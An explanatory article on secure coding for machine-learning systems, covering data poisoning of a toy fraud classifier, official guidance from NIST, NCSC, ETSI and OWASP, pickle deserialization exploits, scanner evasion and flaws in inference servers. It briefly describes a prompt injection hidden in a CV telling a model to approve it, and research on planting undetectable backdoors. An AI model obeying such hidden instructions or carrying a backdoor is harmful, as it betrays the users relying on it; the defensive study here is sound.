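# Secure coding for machine-learning systems: training data, model APIs and the investigation of incidents

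## Why does ordinary secure coding not cover a trained model?

Secure coding is the practice of writing software so that an attacker cannot turn its faults to use. Many of its rules answer particular faults that programmers kept repeating, and one of the best known concerns databases. A web page asks for a customer's name. The program behind it builds a request in SQL, the language of databases, by joining its own text to whatever the visitor typed:

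```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + typed_name + "'"
```

A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer's balance. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, gives the standard fix, which is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the whole command first, with a question mark where the name belongs, and passes the name separately. The database looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody.

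The fix works whatever the visitor types, because the typed text can no longer act as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C credits better defaults with making SQL injection rare in websites. MITRE, the US nonprofit that catalogues software flaws, still ranks it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. A programmer who finds an SQL injection flaw knows which line of code to change, but a flaw in a trained model may not come from any particular line.

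A *vulnerability* is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a system's explicit or implicit security policy. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) took this definition, which they use in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, from the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. Bad code, design decisions and changes in a system's surroundings can all cause a vulnerability. They point out, for example, that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before anyone invented the aeroplane.

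The *attack surface* is every point where an outsider can put something into a system or get something out of it. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also includes points where an attacker can cause an effect. A *trust boundary* is a line in a system where data passes from an untrusted party to one that relies on it. MITRE's *CWE-501* states that data should cross this line only after validation. In the database example, the line runs between the visitor's text box and the query.

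### How a model gets made and served

An imaginary small firm sells fraud detection to online shops. A shop sends the details of a payment, and the firm's classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) returns a number indicating how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. Shops pay for each query. They also report which payments turned out to be honest and which fraudulent, and the firm retrains the classifier on those reports every month.

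The reports go into a table with one labelled row per payment. Training code reads the table, searches for numbers that make the classifier's outputs match the labels, and saves those numbers in a file. A serving program loads the file and connects to the shops through a *model API*, the interface that other programs use to send inputs to a model and receive its outputs.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic machine-learning system into nine components. Four are processes (assembling the dataset, learning, evaluation, and running the finished model), and five are things the processes consume or produce (raw data, datasets, inputs, outputs and the model itself). A code review covers the programs that carry out the processes, but not the model they produce.

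### Weights, logits, scores and gradients

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*, which are set by training and determine what the model does. A useful classifier has a great many weights, but one is enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the classifier looks only at the amount of a payment, $a$, in dollars. For each possible answer it computes a *logit*, the raw number that a model later turns into a probability:

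$$z_{\text{honest}} = 0, \qquad z_{\text{fraud}} = 0.01\,a + b$$

A programmer typed the 0.01 into the source code, but training sets the weight $b$ so that the two logits are equal halfway between the average honest payment and the average fraudulent one. If the reports list honest payments of \$20, \$40 and \$60 and fraudulent ones of \$300, \$400 and \$500, the averages are \$40 and \$400, the halfway point is \$220, and $b = -2.2$.

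The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for answer $i$, $e$ is about 2.718, and the sum runs over all the possible answers. For a payment of \$250, the fraud logit is 0.3. Since $e^{0.3}$ is about 1.35 and $e^0$ is 1, the probability of fraud is 1.35 / 2.35, or 0.57. This probability is a *score* if the API returns it. A score is any number an API returns about how strongly the model favours an answer.

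A shop can also use the softmax probabilities to calculate the difference between the two logits, which equals the natural logarithm of $p_{\text{fraud}}/p_{\text{honest}}$. If it receives 0.574 and 0.426, it can work out that the logits are 0.3 apart, with only rounding error.

A *gradient* is the list of rates at which a model's output or error changes as each input value or weight changes. The toy classifier has one input, so its list has one entry, which is the 0.01 that each extra dollar adds to the fraud logit. (Near \$250, that raises the probability by about 0.0024.) Most modern training relies on gradients with respect to the weights. In *gradient descent*, the training code calculates how the error would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Gradients are also useful to an attacker. The textbook chapter *Security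 and Privacy* explains that they make it much more efficient to search for inputs that fool a model, and that an attacker without them can still improve an input step by step using the model's scores.

How much of this an outsider can see depends on their access. A shop has *query access*, so it can only send inputs and see outputs. Someone who holds the model file has *full access* and can calculate any gradient. (Spring and colleagues use these terms instead of the older "black box" and "white box".) Model extraction narrows the gap between the two by using a model's outputs to recover its weights or build a working imitation.

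### Every line approved, and the model still wrong

Suppose one shop falsely reports a fraudulent \$680 payment as honest. The average honest payment rises from \$40 to \$200, the halfway point moves from \$220 to \$300, and $b$ becomes −3.0 after training. The \$250 payment that scored 0.57 for fraud last month now scores 0.38, and if the shops block only scores above 0.5, they let it through.

Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It doesn't require any change to the source code, so a firm can still ship a compromised model after a reviewer has read every line of the training code and the serving program and correctly approved each one.

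Checking input, a long-standing rule of secure coding, protects a trained model only in part. The firm can reject a negative amount, or a label that is neither "honest" nor "fraudulent", but it cannot detect a false report from its form when the amount is an ordinary \$680 and the label is "honest". A more basic problem is that training is meant to let data change what the program does, which is what a parameterised query prevents. The firm cannot prevent it here and still have a classifier that learns. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's guidance for AI developers, describes the general problem as a blurring of the boundary between system code and system data.

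Large language models continue to blur the line between data and instructions after training. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a line the candidate has hidden to tell the model to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text, with no built-in separation between them, and predicts what comes next. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also contrasts this with traditional software, which treats untrusted input as data.

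Reviewing training data as carefully as code usually helps, but for some models even clean code and clean data do not rule out a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model misbehave on chosen inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves this for certain algorithms that learn over randomly generated features. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor while using the prescribed algorithm and data, by controlling only the random numbers that start the process. An inspector with the weights, architecture and training data could not detect it. The proof leaves other popular training methods as an open question, and it is not evidence that such backdoors are common.

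A trained model can also be hard to repair. The toy classifier is easy to fix because the firm can delete the false report and retrain, or retype $b$. With a real model, nobody may be able to tell which numbers are at fault. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020, "we do not know what lines of code to change". They mention a flaw in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition lock, which Apple fixed by improving the underlying machine-learning models, without releasing details. Building a new model takes time and money, and Booth and colleagues advise developers to allow for both when they plan their response to a vulnerability. In September 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* reported that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities still lacked known fixes, while small code changes often fix conventional ones.

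### Four levels at which a flaw can lie

Spring and colleagues sort vulnerable products into four levels of abstraction, which helps to show how far coding rules reach.

A flaw at the *configuration* level means that the software is sound but someone has set it up badly. Their example is a Linux machine on which any user can overwrite the system's programs. The equivalent at the fraud firm would be a weights file that any account on its network could overwrite.

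An *implementation* flaw lies in the source code or in the program built from it. One example is CVE-2018-10055, a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws in particular products.) In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. Existing secure coding practice handles this kind of flaw well, even in a machine-learning library.

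A *protocol* is an agreed way of exchanging information, and every program that follows a flawed protocol has the same flaw. The 2020 examples come from ordinary communications, such as Bluetooth. A hypothetical machine-learning example is an industry standard that requires every fraud-detection API to return full-precision probabilities. A firm whose policy is to keep its weights secret would then leak information about them, however well its programmers wrote the server.

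The most abstract level is the *algorithm*, the mathematical procedure. A real machine-learning example is VU#425163, a note in which the CERT Coordination Center warned that an attacker can force classifiers trained by gradient descent to make arbitrary misclassifications. The note concerns the method and names no faulty product.

Classic secure-coding rules work mainly at the implementation level because a rule can only tell a programmer to do something the safe way if a safe way exists. Floating-point arithmetic, the computer's approximate handling of decimals, has known errors that can cause vulnerabilities, and the secure-coding standard for the C language has rules for avoiding them. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure method for gradient descent that a rule could prescribe. Gradient descent also has no owner to receive bug reports, whereas configuration has its own checklists and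 protocols have standards bodies.

Existing tools for rating and cataloguing vulnerabilities also suited flaws at the algorithm level poorly in other ways. When the same researchers applied the standard severity scale to VU#425163, it scored 10.0, the maximum, because scores are based on a reasonable worst case and an algorithm might be running anywhere, including in a car. They suspected that the scale was at fault. The written rules seemed to require a CVE number, but several analysts at the Center preferred to file the problem as a general category of weakness, partly because many organisations must promptly fix anything that has a CVE number.

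*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found eligibility rates above 80% for data poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks (which draw private information out of a model), so a researcher who finds one of these flaws now often has somewhere to report it. In March 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* still described AI as lacking a widely accepted standard for classifying such flaws.

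### The fraud firm's trust boundaries

Data crosses into something that relies on it at four places in the firm's system.

| What crosses | Who might tamper with it | What ordinary rules check | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details sent to the API | A shop, or a thief with its access key | Type, length and format of each field | A well-formed payment shaped to score low for fraud |
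| Monthly reports added to the training table | The same shops | The sender's identity, permitted labels | A well-formed report that is false |
| Outside libraries, datasets and model files | Their publishers, or whoever has broken into the publisher | Known flaws, digital signatures | Data or weights that were bad before anyone signed them |
| The weights file, moving from training to serving | Anyone who can write to the storage | File permissions, checksums | A faithful copy of a model already compromised |

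The scores are sent out to the shops, but they are still part of the attack surface because every answer gives an outsider some information from the system.

At Microsoft, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) drew similar boundaries in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, which told reviewers to assume that an attacker had compromised both the training data and its supplier. Two of their review questions apply directly to the fraud firm: whether it trains on user-supplied inputs, and whether its model returns raw confidence scores. They also described a company that trains on oil-futures data from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the site by SQL injection and alters the figures. This is a familiar kind of flaw, but the company's own reviewers would never see it because it is in somebody else's code.

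The fraud firm has a further problem because the same shops supply reports for training and use the model's API. A dishonest shop can file a false report one month and, after the firm retrains the model, send the API a few payments to see whether the scores have changed.

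## What does official guidance ask of people who write machine-learning code?

The fraud firm's programmers need rules they can apply at the system's four trust boundaries. NIST's most direct guidance is SP 800-218A (2024), in which Booth and colleagues adapted the agency's general Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to AI. It is a *profile*, which adds AI-specific guidance to the general rules in the SSDF, so a team needs both documents.

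The framework consists of short instructions called tasks. The profile suggests a priority for each task and gives most of them recommendations (things an organisation should do), considerations (things it should consider doing) or notes. High means that a task is critically important for secure AI development compared with other tasks. Medium means that it directly supports secure AI development, and Low means that it is good practice but generally no more important than most tasks. Of the 48 tasks, 21 are High, 22 are Medium and five are Low. Six are new, and five of those concern training data or weights.

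All of this applies equally to code that an AI tool wrote, since Booth and colleagues assume that all source code needs checking before use. CIS and SAFECode (2026), two software-security groups, take the same position in their July guide to assessing development practices, which builds on the SSDF.

### Inputs, outputs, data and weights

Under PW.5.1, a High-priority task, teams should follow the secure coding practices that suit their language and environment. For AI, the profile adds that they should log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs, and clean or drop any that have problems. They should also encode inputs and outputs so that they cannot run as unauthorised code.

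Encoding works on the same principle as the parameterised query. Suppose a language model writes a product description that contains a `<script>` tag, which a browser treats as the start of a program. If the web page encodes `<` as `&lt;`, the browser displays the tag as text instead of running it. Programmers have long encoded text from visitors this way, and PW.5.1 extends the practice to text from the model.

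Output validation is harder to define. The fraud firm can check that every score lies between 0 and 1, but the poisoned classifier's 0.38 passes that check, as does the correct 0.57. Logging everything also creates a large store of payment details that the firm has to protect.

PW.3 is a new practice on the integrity of data. (Reviewers should say which document they mean when they cite it, because in the main framework PW.3 is a retired number that once belonged to a practice on third-party software.) It has three tasks:

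- PW.3.1, High: analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before training on it. The profile also recommends verifying the data's integrity and its *provenance*, the record of where data or a model came from and what has happened to it since.
- PW.3.2, Medium: track provenance, and document which data has none.
- PW.3.3, Medium: include adversarial samples, meaning inputs built to fool the model, in training and testing.

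A provenance check would not catch the dishonest shop's \$680 report, because it came from a known customer and reached the firm unaltered. Only an analysis of the content might catch it. The profile lists several methods for that, including anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, but gives no thresholds.

The three tasks under PS.1 are all rated High priority. PS.1.1 extends the protection of source code to weights, training pipelines and reward models (models that grade another model's answers during training). Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to weights, and suggest that organisations consider preventing all human access to them. PS.1.2 covers unauthorised access and changes to data, and PS.1.3 covers the same risks for weights. Teams should store weights apart from the training data and protect them in proportion to the risk. The options include encryption,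 digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash.

### Scanning, testing and finding causes

PW.7.1 (Medium) extends the organisation's code-review policy to the code for AI models, and PW.7.2 (High) adds a recommendation to scan all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. No scanner can find every backdoor, given the 2022 proof that a dishonest trainer can plant some undetectably. PW.8.1 and PW.8.2, both High, cover testing, from ordinary unit tests to *red teaming*, in which testers play the attacker. Teams should retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a data source, which at the fraud firm means every month.

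The profile puts much less emphasis on safer model files. *Deserialization* means rebuilding program objects from a stored file, and in some formats it can run code hidden in the file, a long-standing problem in machine-learning software. The profile addresses this in a single consideration, that teams should "consider using secure model serialization mechanisms". It appears under PW.6.1, a Low-priority task about compilers and build tools. PW.4.4, a High-priority task, includes a recommendation to scan acquired models for malicious content, so looking for hidden code ranks above choosing a format that cannot hold any. The low rank may simply reflect where the item was placed, since both PW.6 tasks are Low.

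PW.9.1, which covers secure default settings, is rated Medium priority and has no AI-specific additions. It gives no guidance on whether an API should return scores by default.

The four tasks under RV.3, on finding the root causes of vulnerabilities, are all Medium priority. Only RV.3.1 has an AI-specific item, which notes that being able to review training data afterwards can help identify some causes. This requires somebody to have kept the data, which is only a consideration under PS.1.2. Documenting the whole training process is a recommendation, but it falls under PS.3.1, a Low-priority task. After an incident, a firm that had carried out only the High-priority recommendations would have logs of its model's inputs and outputs, but perhaps not its training data.

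### Where the profile stops

Booth and colleagues cover collecting data, designing, training and evaluating models, and building them into other software. They exclude deployment and operation, as the main framework does. PO.5.1 therefore recommends limiting how fast and how much people use a model *during development*. The profile lists disclosure of information and theft of weights among the threats a team should consider, but has no task on what a live API should return to callers.

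The NIST guidance also covers only generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of weights, so a small fraud classifier falls outside its scope. The firm can still use the tasks, most of which make sense for any trained model, but NIST did not set their priorities with such a system in mind.

*Machine learning principles*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has a wider scope. It covers almost any kind of machine learning except reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it also covers the deployment, operation and retirement of a model.

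Principle 1.3, "minimise an adversary's knowledge", concerns what an organisation publishes rather than API output. If a firm announces that it built its product by further training a particular open model, an attacker can download that model, develop an attack with full access to it, and then try the attack on the firm's version. NCSC advises organisations to review marketing material, academic papers and open-source contributions for such details before release, while weighing the benefits of sharing.

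NCSC advises in principle 3.1 that a model should return only the required answer unless a user or another process needs more detail. It suggests different levels of detail for ordinary users, engineers and administrators, and asks whether those who need the underlying values could receive them less precisely or less often. The default setting should be secure against common threats. NCSC also warns that some attacks need only the final answer, though they are harder to carry out.

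NCSC is also blunter than NIST about poisoned data. It notes that researchers have tested techniques for finding poisoned examples mainly in academic settings, and recommends using untrusted data only as a last resort. The fraud firm can't follow that advice, because the shops' reports are the only labels it has. Principle 4.1 suits the firm better. It defines any use of data from live operation to change a model as *continual learning*. Under this principle, teams should treat each retrained model as new, and it may need tests as rigorous as those before the original release.

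### The joint guidelines, ETSI and OWASP

NCSC wrote the principles partly to underpin the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which it published in November 2023 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, which are for providers of AI systems, including those who build on somebody else's model. The guidelines recommend controls on the query interface to stop people extracting confidential information, but don't specify which controls to use.

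The baseline security requirements for AI from ETSI, a European standards body, come closer to something an auditor could use. ETSI published them as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later as a European standard, EN 304 223. They contain 13 principles and separate what developers "shall" do from what they "should" do. For example, a developer who offers an API to outsiders "shall" apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the rate of queries.

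The OWASP lists are catalogues of common risks with suggested fixes. Booth and colleagues tied many of their tasks to the 2023 list for applications built on large language models, where LLM10 was model theft. OWASP has since reorganised the list, and in the 2025 edition LLM10 is "unbounded consumption", which covers excessive use of a model and includes model extraction. The entry includes the unusually concrete advice to restrict the logits and log-probabilities that an API exposes.

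### Who has to follow any of this?

None of these documents binds a private company by itself. SP 800-218A is voluntary for organisations outside government. NIST wrote it to carry out an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the agency has kept the profile in place. According to Comply Defense's *Secure Software Development Framework*, a glossary entry for defence and public-sector suppliers, the SSDF becomes enforceable only when a regulation, agency policy or contract incorporates it. A shop could write it into a contract. Booth and colleagues suggest that buyers and producers agree in writing who is responsible for each task and how each will attest that it has done its part.

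The NCSC principles, the joint guidelines and the OWASP lists are advice. The "shall" requirements in ETSI's standard apply to anyone who claims to meet the standard or has promised a customer to do so. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal cybersecurity requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The framework the profile builds on is being revised. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft for public comment, proposed new practices on continuous improvement and reliable software updates. It also added examples that would help the fraud firm, such as choosing input formats that are easy to validate, banning passwords written into code, and checking whether an outside library has changed owners. The draft's list of changes contains nothing specific to AI.

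NIST planned to issue the final version of SSDF 1.2 by 31 March 2026. On 13 April, its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final and SP 800-218A as the AI supplement to that version. Comply Defense describes version 1.2 as released, which may refer only to the draft, and advises readers to check which version applies to them.

Official guidance issued in 2026 also covers the *software bill of materials*, a list of a program's components. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) describes a new baseline for these lists from CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and 15 international agencies. The list must now cover every component, including components of components, and give a hash for each. Its author must also distinguish unknown information from withheld information. The baseline applies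 to AI systems but has no fields specific to them. For those, it refers readers to separate guidance that CISA issued with the G7's cybersecurity group in May.

### Is the guidance too general to code from?

A programmer could fairly complain that two people can follow PW.5.1 and write code that behaves differently. Suppose the fraud firm accepts payments up to \$50,000 and a programmer has to validate the amount. Either of these lines seems to do it:

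```
if amount <= 0 or amount > 50000: reject()
if not (0 < amount <= 50000): reject()
```

The two lines are equivalent for ordinary numbers but not for NaN ("not a number"), a special value that can appear when a calculation goes wrong. Every comparison in these lines is false for NaN, so the first line accepts it and the second rejects it. With the first line, if a fault in a shop's software sends NaN, the toy classifier computes a fraud score of NaN. The shop blocks only scores above 0.5, and that comparison is also false for NaN, so the payment goes through. A reviewer whose only guidance is "validate inputs" could approve either line.

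One defence of general guidance is that it has to leave room for different systems. In the draft of version 1.2, Booth and colleagues argue that high-level practices can serve any sector, from office software to industrial control, and they let each organisation define terms such as "sensitive data" and "well-secured". This argument is convincing for limits and thresholds. A \$50,000 ceiling suits most online shops but not a yacht broker, and a ban on scores would harm shops that choose their own cut-off.

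This argument is less convincing for checks that barely vary between systems. Almost nobody wants to accept NaN as a price or load a weights file that fails its hash check. NIST has partly accepted the point, since its general framework includes examples of how to carry out the tasks, but the AI profile has no column for them. In 2024 Booth and colleagues wrote that the profile's recommendations describe the "what", and that NIST was considering adding examples of the "how" in a future version.

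Meanwhile, a team can write its own rules under the existing clauses. A reviewer could check each rule below by reading the code, its settings or its release records.

| Rule | Clause it makes concrete |
|---|---|
| The API rejects any amount that is not a finite number within the stated range, before the model runs. | PW.5.1: validate inputs |
| Every web page encodes model-written text before displaying it. | PW.5.1: encode outputs |
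| The training job stops if the hash of a data file differs from the approved one. | PW.3.1: verify integrity |
| Every training row names its source and date, or carries the label "unknown". | PW.3.2: track provenance |
| The serving program's account can read the weights file but cannot change it. | PS.1.3: least privilege |
| The loader accepts only a model format that cannot contain executable code. | PW.6.1: secure serialization |
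| The release script refuses a retrained model until that exact file has passed the security tests. | PW.8.2: retest after retraining |
| The API returns only the fields on a written list, and scores are off by default. | NCSC principle 3.1: limit output |
| Every model release points to a saved copy of its training data. | PS.1.2 and RV.3.1: keep data for later review |

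## Which coding faults recur in machine-learning software, and how are they prevented?

Coding rules are most useful where programmers often go wrong. Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues, in *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, looked for those places in 278 open-source projects that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples, as the fraud firm does). The projects contained 36,022 scripts in Python, the main language of machine learning. The researchers ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns without running it. They then read the flagged code to remove false alarms and matched the rest to MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. They counted 3,964 weaknesses of 22 types, and these were the most common:

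| Weakness | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially dangerous function | 1,328 | Loading a file in Python's pickle format |
| Command injection (two categories) | 737 | Starting another program through the shell |
| Predictable random numbers | 509 | Using Python's ordinary random-number generator |
| Badly handled errors | 364 | Catching an error and carrying on |
| Insecure temporary files | 220 | Keeping a model in a fixed folder under `/tmp` |
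| XML injection | 207 | Parsing an XML file from an untrusted source |

About 8% of the scripts (2,982) contained at least one weakness. (The study reports higher percentages, from 9.22% for projects on GitHub to 15.90% for projects in ModelZoo, a collection of published models, probably because it averages over projects.) Training-related scripts made up a tenth of the total but contained 24% of the weaknesses.

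These counts overstate the danger. One of the study's examples of a dangerous function is `import subprocess`, which only lets a script start other programs. This may partly explain why more than half of the scripts with command injection also had a "dangerous function". The random-number example appears to choose display colours, where predictability does no harm. The hard-coded password example looks like a language model's marker for unknown words. The study also counts each hard-coded password under two categories. Some findings are plainly real, though, such as the access key and secret that a music-classification project published in a settings file.

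Bandit reads only Python, so the study also says nothing about the compiled C++ code that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning.

### How a model file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many libraries use it to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which is why deserialization can run code:

1. When a program saves an object, pickle calls the object's `__reduce__` method. A programmer can write this method to return any function, along with arguments for it.
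2. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file.
3. When another program loads the file, a small interpreter called the Pickle Machine follows the instructions in order. One instruction imports the named function and another calls it.
4. Whatever the function returns becomes the loaded object.

By default, the function can be almost anything that Python can import. This harmless class shows the effect:

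```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This ran during loading",))
```

Anyone who loads a saved `Greeting` sees the message, even on a computer that doesn't have the class. An attacker would instead name a function that runs shell commands. Checking the loaded object doesn't help, because the function runs before the object exists.

Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Attackers have used pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, to steal credentials and take remote control of victims' machines. By March 2025, the *PickleBall* study covered 16,661 Hugging Face repositories, each with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% of them contained a pickle model, and 21% offered no other format. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most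 downloaded models.

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, list code injection as an attack type separate from prompt injection. They matched code injection to entries on unsafe model files in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, but found no counterpart in NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

### Safer loading, and two "safe" modes that failed

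PyTorch has used *weights-only loading* by default since version 2.6. The file is still a pickle, but the loader imports functions only from a short approved list.

The *safetensors* format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, cannot hold instructions such as "call this function". The file has a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The program that loads the file must get the model's code from somewhere else, and that code needs checking too. NIST's profile mentions safe formats only under a Low-priority task.

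Publishers also often keep the old pickle file beside the safe one. Kellas and colleagues found that people who adapt a model released in a safe format sometimes add a new pickle file containing their training settings. A program that loads the first file it finds may still load the pickle.

In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier. A crafted file could run code even when the programmer had set `weights_only=True`, which is meant to prevent that. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. A code reviewer looking only at the call to `torch.load` would have approved it, because the fault was in the installed library.

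Keras, another machine-learning library, had a similar failure without pickle. A `.keras` file is an archive that includes a description of the model's layers in JSON, a plain-text data format. In CVE-2025-1550, an attacker could edit the description to name other Python functions and their arguments, and Keras would call them during loading even with `safe_mode=True`. Version 3.9 fixed this. A loader that looks up names in a JSON file and calls them has much the same weakness as pickle, even though JSON cannot run code.

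A team therefore needs to specify a minimum library version as well as a safe setting. It can also open unfamiliar models in a separate process with no network connection or credentials, so that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the loader finds little to steal.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

A scanner checks a model file against a list of known dangerous functions (a denylist) and raises an alarm if it finds one. The list can never be complete, because Python has a great many functions and some can call others indirectly. Weights-only loading instead uses an allowlist, which permits only approved functions. This is safer but also blocks harmless models. Among 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found 219 with at least one model that the default allowlist would reject. Flair, a text-processing library, switched off the protection so that its own models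 would load.

Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, writes a separate allowlist for each type of model. It reads the source code of the library that defines the model and works out which functions are needed to rebuild the model. During loading, it replaces any unlisted import with a dummy object, which stops the program if anything tries to use it. A model can therefore still load if the replaced item is only a leftover training record.

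The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 apparently harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, and compared it with two scanners and PyTorch's weights-only loader.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged, of 84 | Honest models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 44 | 252 |
| Weights-only loading | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

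ModelScan missed five files because they used functions absent from its denylist. It missed three more because they fetched their harmful part only while running, and in one the scanner stopped at an early "end" instruction without reading the rest. ModelTracer monitors a model as it loads for a few kinds of system activity, such as opening a network connection. It missed files that read or wrote data on the disk.

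The scanners might do worse against new attacks than these figures suggest. Scanners had originally found 82 of the 84 malicious models, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners, so the sample contains few files of the kind that scanners overlook.

PickleBall's advantage over weights-only loading comes from four libraries. The weights-only loader rejected all 95 of their models, while PickleBall loaded 46, including 17 of 18 from Flair but only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, an image-recognition library. In another library, PickleBall failed to load two models that the weights-only loader accepted. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

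Loading took a median of 1.75% longer with PickleBall. That comparison used the Python version of pickle rather than the faster C version, so the slowdown for ordinary users could be larger. An attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. PickleBall does not check the weights for backdoors.

For a firm that can choose its format, accepting only safetensors is simpler. PickleBall is more useful to people who depend on models that exist only as pickles.

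### Servers that copied the same flaw

Deserialization is also a risk when a model is running. Large models often run on several machines, and a programmer can use pickle to send Python objects between them. ZeroMQ, a messaging library, has a Python function called `recv_pyobj` that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. An attacker who can send a message to that connection can run code on the machine.

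Meta's Llama Stack had this flaw (CVE-2024-50050), which its developers fixed by replacing pickle with JSON. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported the same flaw in several other inference servers (programs that run models and answer queries), including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Oligo traced part of the spread to copied code, including a vulnerable SGLang file with a comment marking it as adapted from vLLM.

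NVIDIA fixed the flaw in TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254). vLLM's flaw (CVE-2025-30165) is in an older engine that was already off by default, and its maintainers chose not to fix it because the change would be invasive. They advised users to run systems with that engine on a secure network.

To prevent this, programmers can send plain data in a fixed format, check who sent it, and accept connections only from the machines that need them. Bhuiyan and colleagues found 50 cases of code that accepted connections on every network interface, which can expose an internal service to outsiders. Teams also need to record where copied code came from, so that they know which other projects' security notices to follow.

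Safe file formats and allowlists don't prevent memory errors in the compiled code underneath. A *sparse* array saves space by listing only the positions and values of its non-zero entries. If a caller sends one with a stated length of 100 but a value at position 900, a server that expands it without checking writes outside the memory set aside for the array. CVE-2025-62164 in vLLM was a flaw of this kind. Callers could submit arrays in place of a text prompt, and PyTorch had stopped checking sparse arrays by default. An attacker could crash the server or possibly execute code on it.

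Models that accept images and video also depend on media decoders, which have a long history of memory errors. CVE-2026-22778, also in vLLM, combined two faults. An error message about an invalid image revealed a memory address to the caller, and a decoder for JPEG 2000 images could write past the end of its buffer. Together, these faults could let a caller run code on the server. A team can reduce these risks by checking sizes and positions before calling compiled code, returning generic error messages, updating decoders promptly and running them in a separate process with few permissions.

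**Code that comes with a model.** Some published models need their own Python code. Hugging Face's Transformers library can download and run this code if the `trust_remote_code` option is on. Turning it on gives the model's publisher as much control as installing their software would. A flaw in vLLM, CVE-2025-66448, allowed code from another repository named in a model's configuration to run even with the option set to false. A team that needs such code can review one version, save a copy and load only that copy.

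### When a model's answer becomes a command

Suppose the fraud firm adds a language model so that shops can ask about their payments in plain English. The model writes an SQL query, and the program runs it. If the model writes the whole command, a parameterised query no longer gives the usual protection, because the command itself is untrusted.

The firm can instead write the query in advance:

```sql
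SELECT amount, status FROM payments WHERE shop_id = ? AND day = ?
```

The model supplies only the day. The server fills in `shop_id` from the shop's login, so the model can't obtain another shop's records whatever it writes. The database account should also be read-only.

The same approach works for the shell. A program can limit the model to a fixed set of operations and pass the model's text as a separate argument, without a shell to interpret it. In web pages, programmers encode the model's text as they would a visitor's. An early example of a program running unsafe model output was CVE-2023-29374 in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. One component used a model to turn a maths question into Python and then ran the result, so a crafted question could make it run other code.

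*Tool calls*, in which a model asks a program to take an action, need a further check. A request to refund \$250 for payment 8841 may be well formed, but the program must still check that the payment belongs to this shop, that the refund doesn't exceed the original amount, and that the person using the system may issue refunds. The software that connects models to tools can also have ordinary flaws. In April 2026, LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to language models, published a notice about a command-injection flaw involving an Anthropic toolkit for connecting models to tools.

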